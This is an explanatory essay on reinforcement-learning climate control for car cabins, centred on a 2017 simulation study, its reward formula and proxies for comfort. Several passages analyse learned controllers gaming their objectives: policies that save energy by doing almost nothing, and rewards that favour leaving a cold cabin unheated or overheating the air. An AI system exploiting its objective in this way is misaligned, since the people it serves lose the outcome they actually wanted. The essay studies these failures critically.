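# From hand-written rules to learned objectives in control engineering

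## Controllers written as rules and controllers trained on an objective

A controller is a procedure that uses a machine's sensor measurements to determine what the machine does next. A thermostat is one, and so is the software that runs a car's heating and cooling. For most of the history of control engineering, people wrote controllers by hand, as formulas or if-then rules. In reinforcement learning, engineers instead write an objective, a formula that scores how well the machine behaves over time, and a learning program searches for a controller that scores well.

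In *Reinforcement Learning-based Thermal Comfort Control for Vehicle Cabins*, Brusey, Hintea and colleagues (2017) trained a controller for a simulated car cabin that beat several hand-written ones on both comfort and energy use. They argued that learning changes the designer's job from coding "boolean or fuzzy rule sets" to deciding how to model the occupants' comfort and how much that comfort matters relative to noise, a clear windscreen and energy use.

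### Sensors, set-points and feedback

A sensor measures something and an actuator changes something. The Ford patent *Method and system for modifying a linear control algorithm* (Davis, Sieja and colleagues, 1996) describes a typical car in which sensors measure the temperatures of the cabin, the outside air and the engine coolant, as well as the heat of the sun. The actuators are a variable-speed blower, a flap that blends heated with cooled air, and doors that steer the air and set how much of it recirculates. The set-point is the temperature the driver selects. Feedback means that the controller compares the measured value with the set-point, acts on the difference (the error), and then measures again, so the effect of each action becomes part of the next input.

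The simplest feedback controller is the on-off, or bang-bang, controller. A heater under on-off control starts when the temperature falls to a lower limit and stops when it reaches the set-point. Between those temperatures, the heater stays on if it was on and off if it was off. Without that gap, it would switch constantly and wear out, but the gap makes the temperature swing. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, simulated a heated room with a gap of 1 °C. The temperature swung by about 1.7 °C, more than the gap, because heat kept arriving for a while after the heater stopped.

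A proportional controller increases the heater's output as the error grows. This removes the swing, but the controller needs some error to hold the heater above its resting output, so the temperature settles slightly away from the set-point. In the same simulation, a 3 °C drop outdoors left the room 0.33 °C below the set-point (the disturbance divided by one plus the loop's overall gain of 8, or 3/9). Most heating and cooling loops therefore add an integral term, which keeps growing as long as any error remains.

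Brusey and colleagues wrote both kinds for a cabin with a target of 24 °C. Their bang-bang controller runs the fan at its maximum of 100 litres per second until the cabin is within 1 °C of the target, then drops it to 1 litre per second. Their proportional controller sets the fan speed $v$ from the sensor temperature $T$ by

$$v = 100 - 99\,e^{-|T-24|/10}$$

which gives about 64 litres per second at 34 °C, 10 at 25 °C and 1 at 24 °C. Strictly speaking that is an exponential and not a proportion, but the idea is the same.

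### Boolean and fuzzy rules

A real car meets more conditions than one such line can cover. The European version of the Ford patent, *Method and system for controlling an automotive hvac system* (1998), gives the formula that engineers commonly started from, with temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit:

$$\text{control} = \text{offset} - K_1\,\text{sun} + K_2(\text{set} - 75) + K_3(75 - \text{outside}) + K_4(\text{set} - \text{inside})$$

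The output is a single number that controls both the blower and the blending flap. Engineers find the four constants by testing, and the best values may vary by season. The Ford inventors give a hypothetical example in which the best value in tests for one constant is 0.45 in winter, 0.50 in spring and 0.60 in summer. *Adaptive automatic climate control method for a motor vehicle* (Kelly and Pawlak, 2003), a later patent application from the parts maker Delphi, describes look-up tables that engineers calibrate to suit "a typical driver".

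For situations the formula handles badly, engineers add boolean rules, whose conditions are either true or false. Davis and colleagues describe one for cold mornings. The heater can't warm the cabin until the engine is warm, so the rule keeps the blower off while the coolant is below a threshold temperature. When the coolant crosses the threshold, the cabin is still cold and the error is large, so the blower goes straight to its highest speed and loudly blows all the cold air left in the ducts onto the driver's feet. The rule and the formula are each sensible, but the sudden switch from one to the other causes discomfort.

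Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh set out in 1965, removes the jump by letting a condition be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An engineer draws a curve, called the membership function, that sets the degree to which each temperature counts as "hot". Davis and colleagues thought this especially suited comfort, since people describe comfort in phrases like "slightly cold". Their blower needed five rules, of the form "if the cabin is close to the set temperature, the blower tends toward a low speed". On a cold morning, the fuzzy version holds the blower at its minimum until the coolant reaches 110 °F (43 °C), then raises the speed gradually as the coolant warms to 180 °F (82 °C). Davis and colleagues also point out that an engineer can adjust one part of the behaviour, such as the blower speed for defrosting, without changing the rest.

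The fuzzy controller in the cabin study has two inputs, the cabin sensor and the temperature of the interior mass (seats, dashboard and other solid parts). Each can be cold, neutral or hot, which makes nine combinations. For each one, the engineer has written a vent temperature and then a fan speed:

| Cabin sensor | Interior cold | Interior neutral | Interior hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | high / high | high / high | high / medium |
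| Neutral | medium / low | medium / low | medium / low |
| Hot | low / medium | low / high | low / high |

Suppose the cabin sensor reads 25.5 °C and the interior is at 30 °C. Brusey and colleagues define neutral as 24 ± 1 °C, with a ramp where neutral shades into hot. They don't give the width of the ramp, so let it run from 25 to 27 °C. A reading of 25.5 °C is a quarter of the way along, and so it is neutral to degree 0.75 and hot to degree 0.25. The interior is simply hot, to degree 1. Two of the nine entries now apply. A rule with two conditions holds to the degree of its weaker condition, which gives:

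- neutral sensor, hot interior: medium vent temperature and low fan, with strength 0.75
- hot sensor, hot interior: low vent temperature and high fan, with strength 0.25

The last step is to blend. In the study a low vent temperature means below 10 °C and medium means around 20 °C, while a low fan is below 30 litres per second and a high fan above 70. Taking those figures as typical values and averaging them by strength, the vent temperature comes to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 17.5 °C, and the fan speed to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 40 litres per second. (Fuzzy controllers often use a more elaborate recipe for this step, but a weighted average shows the principle.)

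If the same table were boolean, with the boundary between neutral and hot at 26 °C, the fan would jump from 30 to 70 litres per second as the reading rose from 25.9 to 26.1 °C. In the fuzzy version, it goes from 48 to 52 litres per second.

*Vehicle HVAC System Control Using Fuzzy Logic*, a demonstration from the engineering software company MathWorks, uses nine rules to set the airflow and turn the air conditioning on or off, based on the outside and cabin temperatures. Another engineer would write these rules differently. Most of them call for low airflow, which the accompanying text says is to save fan power. It adds that the air never stops entirely because carbon dioxide would build up. The engineer considered fan power and carbon dioxide when choosing the airflow levels, but neither appears in the rules.

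### How a learner finds a policy

Reinforcement learning describes the problem in a few standard terms. The state is what the controller knows about the situation at a given moment, such as the temperatures. An action is one setting of the actuators. After every action the learner receives a reward, a single number. A policy is a mapping from states to actions, so it is a controller in the sense above, and the word usually refers to one that a learner has produced. The aim is to maximise the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

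$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below one.

A toy cabin shows the mechanism. It can be hot, warm or comfortable, and its fan has two settings. On high, the fan cools the cabin by one level per step until it is comfortable. On low, the temperature stays the same. The setup specifies a penalty of 1 point for each step spent hot or warm, a further 0.3 for each step on high, and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, but not when the fan should run.

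For each pair of state and action, the learner keeps an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. All estimates start at zero. At each step, the learner takes the action with the higher estimate, or low if they tie. It then replaces that action's estimate with the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the highest estimate in the new state. Each pass starts in a hot cabin and ends in a comfortable one.

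| After pass | Hot, fan low | Hot, fan high | Warm, fan low | Warm, fan high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −1.90 | −2.20 | −1.90 | −1.30 |
| 3 | −2.71 | −2.47 | −1.90 | −1.30 |

After one pass, low looks better in both states because it carries a smaller penalty. The second pass counts the penalty for staying warm again, and high now looks better for the warm cabin. This effect reaches the hot cabin only in the third pass. From the fourth pass on, the learner follows three good rules that nobody wrote: run the fan on high while the cabin is hot, keep it on high while the cabin is warm, and switch to low once it is comfortable.

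With the discount factor $\gamma$ at zero, the learner would compare −1 with −1.3, leave the fan on low and keep the cabin hot for ever. In this toy problem, turning the fan up in a hot cabin gives a better return only once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.48. Brusey and colleagues set theirs at 0.99 because their reward is given only for being in comfort, not for moving towards it, and comfort can take a long time to reach from an extreme starting temperature. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead still keeps 37% of its undiscounted value.

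Their actual problem is much larger. The state consists of the temperatures of the cabin air, the interior mass and the outside air. The 60 actions combine four fan speeds, five vent temperatures and three positions of the recirculation flap. The reward is 0 when the equivalent temperature (one figure that combines air temperature, radiant heat, air speed and clothing) is within 1 °C of 24 °C, and −1 otherwise. A penalty for energy use is then subtracted. Temperatures vary continuously, so no table could hold a row for every state. They therefore used a method in which similar states share their estimates. Each update moves an estimate only a hundredth of the way towards its new value. They note that methods of this kind may oscillate and never settle on the best policy.

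The toy learner did not need to act at random, because all its starting estimates were too high. Whenever an action did worse than estimated, the learner tried the other one. In general, a learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest can miss a better one that it has hardly tried. The usual remedy is exploration, which means acting at random some of the time. Brusey and colleagues had their learner pick a random action 16% of the time for the first 190,000 training runs, and never after that.

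Passengers would not want to sit in a car that does this, so the learner was trained on a simulator made of three heat-balance equations, with constants chosen to match a Jaguar XJ. Each run began from random temperatures, with the cabin air anywhere between 0 and 50 °C. The 200,000 runs covered about 6.3 years of simulated time and took 85 minutes on one processor.

### What the engineer writes

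The cabin study contains both kinds of controller for the same car, which makes the two lists of work easy to compare.

| | Fuzzy rule set | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cabin sensor and interior temperature | Cabin air, interior and outside temperatures |
| Behaviour of the car | Only in the engineer's head | A simulator |
| Actions | A vent temperature and fan speed for each of nine combinations | A list of 60 permitted settings |
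| Aims | Only in the engineer's head | A formula for comfort and energy |
| Technical settings | Limits of "cold", "low" and so on, ramp widths, blending method | Discount factor, exploration rate, learning rate, length of a run |

The right-hand column is much the same for buildings. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), the engineers specified five state variables, permitted ranges for the actions (25 to 35 °C for the cooling set-point, for example), a simplified building model for training, and a reward that combines energy use and discomfort with a weight of 0.1. Model predictive control, like learning, begins from a stated objective.

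The cabin study uses the range 24 ± 1 °C in both the rule set and the objective. In the rule set, this range defines "neutral", and different outputs begin to take over outside it. The objective has no discomfort penalty within the range, and the learner must find the vent temperature and fan speed to use both inside and outside it.

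## The car cabin study and the argument drawn from it

Brusey and colleagues trained and tested their policy entirely in simulation, so the results depend on how the simulator calculates the equivalent temperature, which should stay within 24 ± 1 °C, and the energy that heating and cooling use.

### The simulated cabin

The simulator treats the cabin as one volume of air in contact with one block of solid material, which stands for the seats, dashboard and other interior parts. Three equations balance the heat going in against the heat going out and the heat stored:

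$$\dot{Q}_h + I_{in}(T_{amb} - T_c) = I_{fan}(T_x - T_c)$$

$$k\,C_c \frac{dT_c}{dt} = \dot{Q}_{occ} + \dot{Q}_{sol} + I_{fan}(T_x - T_c) - \frac{T_c - T_{amb}}{R_c} + \frac{T_m - T_c}{R_m}$$

$$\frac{T_c - T_m}{R_m} = C_m \frac{dT_m}{dt}$$

The four temperatures are those of the cabin air ($T_c$), the interior ($T_m$), the outside air ($T_{amb}$) and the air from the vents ($T_x$). The $I$ terms are air flows, the $R$ terms are resistances to heat flow and the $C$ terms are heat capacities. In the top equation, the heating or cooling power $\dot{Q}_h$ and the fresh air from outside together account for the heat that the vents deliver. In the middle equation, the cabin air gains heat from the vents, the sun (a constant 150 W), the occupant (120 W) and the interior, and loses heat through the car's shell. The net heat changes the air's temperature. The equation includes the factor $k$, set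 to 8, because real cabin air warmed and cooled much more slowly than its theoretical heat capacity implies. In the bottom equation, the interior exchanges heat only with the cabin air.

The interior responds slowly. Its constants correspond to 157 kg of steel that exchanges 81 W with the air for each degree of difference. If the air stayed at a fixed temperature, the interior would need about 14.5 minutes to close 63% of the gap. This delay matters because the interior makes up about half of the equivalent temperature:

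$$T_e = \begin{cases} 0.5\,(T_c + T_m) & \text{air speed } v \le 0.1 \text{ m/s} \\[4pt] 0.55\,T_c + 0.45\,T_m + \dfrac{0.24 - 0.75\sqrt{v}}{1.7}\,(36.5 - T_c) & v > 0.1 \text{ m/s} \end{cases}$$

The 1.7 is one plus 0.7, the clothing value for long trousers and short sleeves. To estimate the air speed at the occupant, Brusey and colleagues divide the vent flow in litres per second by ten. The lowest fan setting, 1 litre per second, counts as still air, while the next, 34 litres per second, counts as a 3.4 m/s wind. If the air and the interior are both at 24 °C, raising the fan by that one step lowers the equivalent temperature from 24 to 15.6 °C. At the higher setting, the whole cabin has to be at about 29 °C to count as comfortable.

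They checked the simulator's temperatures against a Jaguar XJ in a climatic wind tunnel, with sensors at head-rest height. In plots of several warm-ups and cool-downs, the simulated curves broadly followed the measured ones and reproduced an overshoot. The paper gives no figure for the error. Hintea (2014), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, had reported typical errors of 0.86 to 2.21 °C for an earlier cabin simulator, which are large for a comfort range that extends only 1 °C either side of its centre.

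The study had no energy measurements. Its simulator counts the heat that the system adds to or removes from the air and leaves out the fan's electricity. The power figures below therefore refer to heat, and the drain on a car's battery could be quite different.

### The objective, the learner and the tests

At each step the reward is

$$R = R_C - \frac{|\dot{Q}| + 2v_i}{30\,000}$$

where $R_C$ is the comfort part already described (0 within the range, −1 outside it), $\dot{Q}$ is the heating or cooling power in watts and $v_i$ the vent flow in litres per second. Brusey and colleagues explain the 30,000 by saying that a 1% improvement in comfort is equivalent to 300 W. This follows from the formula: one percentage point more time in comfort saves 0.01 points per step on average, and so does using 300 W less. The fan term is tiny. Running the fan at full speed costs as much as 200 W, less than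 a hundredth of the penalty for discomfort.

The policy chooses among vent flows of 1, 34, 67 and 100 litres per second, five vent temperatures spaced evenly from 7 to 60 °C, and a recirculation flap that is open, half open or closed. It does not receive the equivalent temperature as an input, so it has to manage that quantity using the three temperatures it does receive.

The learning method is Sarsa(λ), named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update.

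$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the learner's estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate of 0.01. The learner in the toy cabin used the highest estimate in the new state. Sarsa instead uses the estimate for the action it takes next, even when it picks that action at random, so its estimates reflect the reward lost to exploring. Brusey and colleagues found that performance improved substantially when they turned exploration off late in training.

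The λ in the name, here 0.98, controls how far each correction spreads to earlier steps. The correction shrinks by about 3% with each step back and halves after 23 steps. Without this spreading, the learner would need many episodes to credit the actions that began the cooling with making the cabin comfortable.

The learner stores its estimates in 30 overlapping grids laid over the possible temperatures and actions. Each estimate is the sum of one number from each grid. Ten grids cover all three temperatures, and the other twenty cover only the cabin air temperature. Neighbouring states share most of their grid cells, so an update at 30 °C also changes the estimates at 31 °C.

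Brusey and colleagues tested every controller from the same 200 randomly chosen starting states. They drew temperatures uniformly from 0 to 50 °C for the cabin air and the interior and from 0 to 40 °C outside, discarding only starts where the air and the interior differed by more than 30 °C. The set could therefore include a freezing cabin on a hot day, and extreme starts are far more common in it than in ordinary driving.

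### Results

Brusey and colleagues compared the learned policy with four kinds of hand-written controller. These were the bang-bang, proportional and fuzzy controllers described earlier, and one based on a commercial specification, which resembles the proportional controller but tends to use lower fan speeds. Each hand-written controller ran with three sensors in turn: the air temperature, the average of the air and interior temperatures, and the equivalent temperature. The last column below is recalculated from the printed reward formula, using the comfort and power figures in the same row.

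| Controller and sensor | Time in comfort | Average power | Reported reward per step | Reward by the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 67% | 0.77 kW | −1.2 | −0.36 |
| Bang-bang, average | 55% | 0.88 kW | −1.6 | −0.48 |
| Fuzzy, equivalent | 42% | 1.2 kW | −2.1 | −0.62 |
| Proportional, average | 17% | 0.70 kW | −2.2 | −0.85 |
| Proportional, air | 12% | 0.59 kW | −2.2 | −0.90 |
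| Bang-bang, air | 13% | 0.72 kW | −2.3 | −0.89 |
| Proportional, equivalent | 18% | 0.91 kW | −2.3 | −0.85 |
| Fuzzy, air | 2.2% | 0.76 kW | −2.5 | −1.00 |
| Fuzzy, average | 2.6% | 0.94 kW | −2.7 | −1.01 |
| Commercial, air | 6.6% | 1.3 kW | −2.8 | −0.98 |
| Bang-bang, equivalent | 28% | 2.0 kW | −2.8 | −0.79 |
| Commercial, equivalent | 5.1% | 1.4 kW | −2.9 | −1.00 |
| Commercial, average | 5% | 1.4 kW | −2.9 | −1.00 |

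The learned policy provided more comfort than any of the others. Four of the hand-written controllers used less power, but none of them kept the occupant comfortable more than 17% of the time.

Even 67% sounds poor for a car's climate control, largely because the tests were short. Brusey and colleagues don't state how long a step lasts, but 200,000 episodes of 500 steps covered 6.3 simulated years, or about 2 seconds a step and nearly 17 minutes an episode. A later thesis from the same university, Chen's *Policy gradient reinforcement learning-based vehicle thermal comfort control* (2020), confirms this, giving 200 million seconds for the training and 1,000 seconds for each test. The learned policy thus left the occupant uncomfortable for about 5.5 minutes out of 17, and the best hand-written controller for 7.5. If all of that discomfort came at the start, the two would score about 91% and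 88% over an hour's drive. The 12-point gap in the table comes mostly from how fast each controller brings a very hot or cold cabin into range.

Bang-bang control reached 55% with the average of air and interior temperature but only 28% with the equivalent temperature, even though the equivalent temperature determines the score. The likely reason is that the equivalent temperature depends on the wind from the fan. Suppose the cabin is cooling with the fan at full speed. When the air and interior reach about 31 °C, the wind lowers the equivalent temperature to 25 °C and the controller cuts the fan to its minimum. Without the wind, the equivalent temperature jumps back to 31 °C, and the fan returns to full speed. The average of air and interior doesn't jump like this, and at minimum fan speed it equals the equivalent temperature. So the best hand-written controller did well in good part because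 its sensor happened to suit the comfort formula.

### The reported rewards do not fit the printed formula

The last two columns of the table differ widely. Under the printed formula, the learned policy loses an average of 0.33 points for discomfort on 33% of steps and another 0.026 for using 0.77 kW, which gives a score of −0.36. Brusey and colleagues report −1.2. The discomfort penalty is at most 1, and even 2 kW adds only 0.07. No controller in the table could therefore score below about −1.07 under the formula, yet all thirteen reported scores are lower.

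They are systematic, though. A least-squares fit to the thirteen rows gives a penalty of about 2.06 for each uncomfortable step and 0.68 for each kilowatt, and these weights reproduce every reported reward to within 0.1. Under these weights, one percentage point of comfort changes the reward by 0.0206, as much as about 30 W does, whereas the stated equivalent is 300 W.

The learned policy still comes first under the printed formula. It would come first whenever a percentage point of comfort is valued at more than about 3 W, because the only controllers that use less power provide so little comfort. Lower in the ranking, bang-bang control with the equivalent-temperature sensor moves up from third from last to fourth. Compared with proportional control on air temperature, it adds 16 percentage points of comfort for an extra 1.41 kW, or 88 W a point. The added comfort therefore outweighs the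 extra power if a point is valued at 300 W, but not if it is valued at 30 W.

The improvements in the study's abstract (23% over bang-bang, 43% over proportional, 40% over fuzzy and 56% over commercial control) match the reported rewards, allowing for rounding. The printed formula would give about 26%, 58%, 43% and 64%, so the mismatch does not exaggerate the learned policy's advantage.

The cause is unknown. The manuscript that Brusey and colleagues prepared for the journal *Mechatronics* has the same formula, 300 W figure and table. The learning curves are on the same scale as the table, so a misprint in the table alone is unlikely. One possible cause is the treatment of illegal states, in which a temperature is outside the permitted range. An episode that enters such a state stays there and incurs the worst possible penalty. But these extra penalties would probably affect some controllers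 more than others, in which case two numbers would not fit all thirteen rows so well. Another possible cause is a difference in units. A penalty of 1 for each second of discomfort, with a divisor of 3,000 and steps of 2 seconds, comes to 2 points per uncomfortable step and 0.67 per kilowatt. These are almost exactly the fitted values, though the match does not establish what the program did. Hintea's thesis used a divisor of 1,500 with steps of one second, which also gives 0.67 per kilowatt.

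### Changing the weight on energy

Brusey and colleagues also trained policies with 16 different divisors, from 1,000 to about 31,600. A larger divisor gives energy use less weight, and policies trained with larger divisors mostly used more energy and provided more comfort. The results form a trade-off curve from which a designer could choose a point. At 85 minutes a run, the whole set would take less than a day of computing.

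The curve doubles back in places, for example at a divisor of about 20,000. If every policy were the best possible for its divisor, this could not happen. Let policy A be the best when energy costs $p$ points per watt and policy B the best when it costs a smaller amount, $q$. Write $D$ for a policy's total discomfort and $E$ for its total energy use. Then

$$D_A + pE_A \le D_B + pE_B \quad\text{and}\quad D_B + qE_B \le D_A + qE_A$$

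Adding the two gives $(p-q)(E_A - E_B) \le 0$, so A cannot use more energy than B. Strictly, this holds for the discounted totals that the learner maximises, whereas the published curve shows plain averages. Brusey and colleagues likewise take the doubling back as a sign that some of the learned policies were not the best available for their divisors. A designer who slightly reduces the penalty on energy use might therefore get a policy that is worse on comfort, even though the weights are not at fault.

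### Later learned cabin controllers

Chen returned to the same simulated car with newer learning methods. According to Chen, the 2017 policy was seriously weak at heating a cold car, raising the equivalent temperature only to about 13 °C even with 20% longer training episodes.

The objective may be partly responsible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 2 seconds, a reward loses half its value for every 138 seconds of delay. Suppose that warming the cabin takes a steady 1 kW and keeping it warm afterwards takes no power. Under the printed formula, heating then scores better than leaving the occupant cold only if the cabin becomes comfortable within about 11 minutes. With the penalties fitted to the table, the limit is about 5 minutes. Chen's fastest policy needed 12.5 minutes to warm the cabin from 1 °C, so this objective could favour a policy that leaves a very cold cabin unheated.

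On the 200 original starts, Chen's two best methods, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), kept the occupant comfortable 91 to 95% of the time at 0.65 to 0.87 kW. Both methods train a neural network and limit how much each update can change the policy. They needed a tenth of the simulated experience. But Chen also changed the objective, adding a penalty equal to the distance in degrees from 24 °C. Chen used steps of 10 seconds instead of 2, training episodes of 5,000 seconds, and discounting that gave more weight to later rewards, so it isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from the learning methods.

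Two of Chen's other results help interpret the 2017 figures. Comfort was lower on the 4,000 random starts that Chen had used in training, at 72% for TRPO and 79% for PPO, so the original 200 starts seem to be easier than average. Two simpler learning methods, given the same objective, learned to save energy by doing almost nothing. One kept the occupant comfortable 5% of the time on an average of 7 W, and the other 27% of the time on 89 W.

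Other studies have added new aims and methods. Petre (2018), in *User Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Comfort Control*, followed a suggestion by Brusey and colleagues to learn from the occupants' own responses. Russi (2023), in *Thermal and Air Quality Modeling of an Electric Vehicle Cabin*, added air quality as a third aim beside comfort and energy. Russi's measurements in a real electric car showed that recirculating the air saved up to 30% of the energy but let pollutants build up. Most of Russi's learning runs oscillated, and the only two that behaved as expected brought minor improvements over 24 simulated days. Abukar (2025), in *Adaptive Cabin Climate Control for Battery Electric Vehicles Using TD3 Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for an electric truck that lets the cabin drift from its set temperature when the battery is low. All of these policies that have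 results ran in simulation. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, tested reinforcement learning experimentally, but for powertrain thermal management rather than passenger comfort.

### The argument in premises

Brusey and colleagues conclude that learning "raises the abstraction level" for the designer, from coding rules to weighing comfort, noise, a clear screen and energy. They expect the resulting controllers to improve substantially on hand-written ones. The argument needs five premises:

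1. Designers can measure the things they care about, or something close enough to them.
2. Weights can express how much each of those things matters relative to the others.
3. A learner can find a policy that scores well on the resulting objective.
4. A policy that scores well controls the cabin well.
5. It does so better than the rules an engineer would otherwise have written.

The study supports these claims to very different degrees. The conclusion lists four aims for the designer to weigh, but the study measured only two of them, comfort and energy. Brusey and colleagues say that the reward "could be further extended" to fan noise and a clear windscreen, but they tested neither. Their simulator doesn't model humidity, so it could not have predicted when a window would fog. The only term that bears on noise is the small fan term, which they count as part of energy use, though Chen says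 it also limits noise.

The 16 policies are good evidence that weights can express priorities. Changing one number shifted the balance between comfort and energy roughly as intended, without anyone rewriting a rule. But the mismatch in the rewards is a reason for caution about the same premise. The main value judgement in the design is how much energy a point of comfort is worth, and the published figures leave this uncertain by a factor of ten. A designer who relies on the stated 300 W might get a controller that trades a point of comfort for 30 W.

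Not every learner can optimise a given objective. The 2017 policy succeeded, beating twelve rivals on its own objective even though the reward gave it no credit for getting closer to comfort. But stating an objective was not enough to prevent the doubling back in the trade-off curve, Chen's two idle policies or Russi's oscillating runs.

The step from a high score to good control is the hardest to defend on this evidence, because both are measured with the same formula. In Chen's cool-down tests, the learned policies left the air and the interior at around 30 °C. These conditions still counted as comfortable because moving air lowers the equivalent temperature. A passenger in a strong draught at 30 °C might also find them comfortable, but the tests involved no passengers. Brusey and colleagues expect problems of this sort. They write that if a comfort model leads to poor comfort in practice,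 this helps to identify what the model lacks, and the designer can correct it and train again. This is sensible, but the designer then has to examine how the policy behaves before knowing whether the objective was right.

Brusey and colleagues are more cautious about having beaten hand-written rules in their discussion than in their conclusion. They accept that their own hand-written controllers may fall short of the state of the art. The commercial controller scored so badly that they suspect the simulator or the reward may be missing something important. They also suggest that its designers may have kept the fan slow to reduce noise, and that some drivers would rather be a little too warm than listen to a fan. If so, the commercial controller lost partly because the comparison gave almost no credit for quietness. They call for side-by-side tests in a car to find out how large the improvement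 is.

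## Turning comfort, noise, clarity and energy into numbers

The first premise was that designers can measure what they care about, or something close enough. They usually have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something they can't measure directly. Comfort and annoyance are feelings, and even energy can mean several different quantities. A proxy's omissions matter because a learner will raise its score in any way the formula allows.

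### Comfort

Brusey and colleagues used equivalent temperature to measure comfort. Their formula holds clothing constant, assumes the person is sitting still and leaves out humidity, which they think may be the most significant omission. It also gives the same figure for someone who gets into the car overheated or with a fever as for anyone else.

The formula can also reward overheating the air in a cold car. In still air it is a simple average of the air and interior temperatures, so air at 38 °C around seats at 10 °C counts as 24 °C, the target. At any of the three higher fan speeds, the air would need to be at about 36 °C. Air warms much faster than seats, so a learner could earn the comfort reward early by overheating the air, even though few passengers would be comfortable.

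No sensor in a real car measures equivalent temperature directly. The same research group built a "virtual" sensor that uses machine learning to estimate it from the readings of several cheap sensors. A policy in a car would therefore act on an estimate of equivalent temperature, which is itself a proxy for comfort.

Building engineers mostly use a different index, the Predicted Mean Vote, which the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger developed around 1970. It has six inputs: air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed, humidity, clothing and the heat the body produces. Its output is the average vote to expect from a group of people on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3). The formula is a heat balance:

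$$\text{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right) L$$

$M$ is the heat the body produces, in watts per square metre of skin. $L$ is $M$ minus the heat a comfortable body would lose to the same surroundings. For someone sitting and doing light work, $M$ is about 70, and increasing $L$ by 19 watts per square metre raises the predicted vote by one point.

Fanger based the index on experiments with 1,396 people, mainly of college age, in climate chambers. It is much less accurate in ordinary buildings. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared it with 56,771 votes from field studies around the world. The index predicted the correct point on the scale 34% of the time and was off by about one point on average. A simple model that used only the air temperature was more accurate. Guessing "neutral" every time would have been right 41% of the time, since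 23,035 of the votes were "neutral".

Other checks give similar figures. *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* tests the American and international versions of the index on the same database. Both versions were right about a third of the time, and no more than 5% of the time at the warm end of the scale. The American version had the larger bias, especially when the air moved at 0.2 metres a second or more, as it often does in a car. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* uses 41,977 Chinese records, in which the index was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

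Part of this is unfair to Fanger, who designed the index to predict a group's average vote. People in the same room disagree, and no formula that ignores who they are can predict each person's vote. But Cheung and colleagues also found a systematic error. On their fitted line, a prediction of −3 corresponded to an actual vote of about −1, and a prediction of +3 to about +1.4. A learner with this index in its objective would use energy to correct discomfort that most people don't feel.

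All of these votes come from buildings, and cars are probably harder because conditions in them change within minutes and differ from one part of the body to another. *Environmental conditions driven method for automobile cabin pre-conditioning with multi-satisfaction objectives* proposes an index for cooling a parked car before a drive. It gives a weight of 0.35 to a comfort score based on Fanger's index, 0.3 to energy, 0.2 to hot surfaces and 0.15 to air quality. Hot surfaces have their own score because a steering wheel can be unpleasant to touch even when the air is at a good temperature.

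### A comfort reward that no action can change

A recent study of buildings shows how a respectable index can still fail as part of an objective. Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, trained policies for five simulated homes with batteries and air conditioning. Their comfort reward is

$$r_{\text{comfort}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{PMV}|}{3}$$

which is 1 at neutral and 0 at either end of the scale. It has a weight of 0.2, beside 0.6 for energy and 0.2 for a term that penalises drawing electricity when it is expensive or carbon-heavy. They fixed the air speed and the activity level, and set the clothing by season.

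The paper uses the outdoor temperature in its comfort term because the simulator did not supply the indoor air temperature. It acknowledges this limitation but argues that the comparison between rewards still holds because the same substitute was used throughout. However, a controller can't change the outdoor temperature, so the comfort term in a given hour is the same whatever the policy does, apart from any effect of inputs that the paper leaves unspecified. Adding the same amount to every policy's score doesn't change which policy is best.

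The policy put less strain on the grid than one trained on energy alone. The most likely reason is the electricity-price term, which the energy-only reward lacked. None of the five measures in the results table covers comfort, so readers can't tell from it whether the homes stayed comfortable.

### What a hard comfort band does

The 2017 reward applies the same penalty however far a cabin is outside the comfort band, whether its equivalent temperature is 22 °C or 5 °C.

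Suppose that on a very cold morning the heater can warm the cabin to at most 22 °C, using 1 kW. Each step then scores −1 for discomfort and −0.033 for energy, a total of −1.033. With the heater off and the cabin at 5 °C, each step scores −1. The colder cabin therefore scores higher, although any passenger would choose 22 °C.

The problem is milder inside the band, where an equivalent temperature of 23.0 °C scores the same as 24 °C but takes less heat in winter. A good policy should therefore settle near the bottom of the band in winter and near the top in summer. At the edge, a small sensor error can change the comfort score from full to zero. A penalty that grows with the distance from the target avoids both problems, but the designer then has to decide how much worse 5 °C is than 22 °C.

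The target temperature is also a guess about what the passenger wants. Petre shows a warm-up in which the original learned controller reached neither its own 24 °C target nor the 20 °C that the occupant wanted. Petre replaced the fixed target with the occupant's preferred temperature, using a simulated occupant modelled on 49 trials in a real car. The best resulting policy reached the preferred temperature in 5.6 minutes on average and held it for 86% of the journey. But preferences are hard to predict, and Petre's best model of which temperature people would select was right about 26% of the time during tuning, though it had many temperatures to choose from.

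### Noise

For a given fan, there is a simple rule for how noise depends on speed. Mathson (2008), in *Treatment of Tonal Sound in the Development of Fan Sound Ratings*, gives it in the form that the fan industry uses:

$$L_2 = L_1 + 50 \log_{10}\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

$L$ is the sound power level in decibels and $N$ is the fan's speed. Halving the speed lowers the level by about 15 dB, which cuts the sound power to 1/32.

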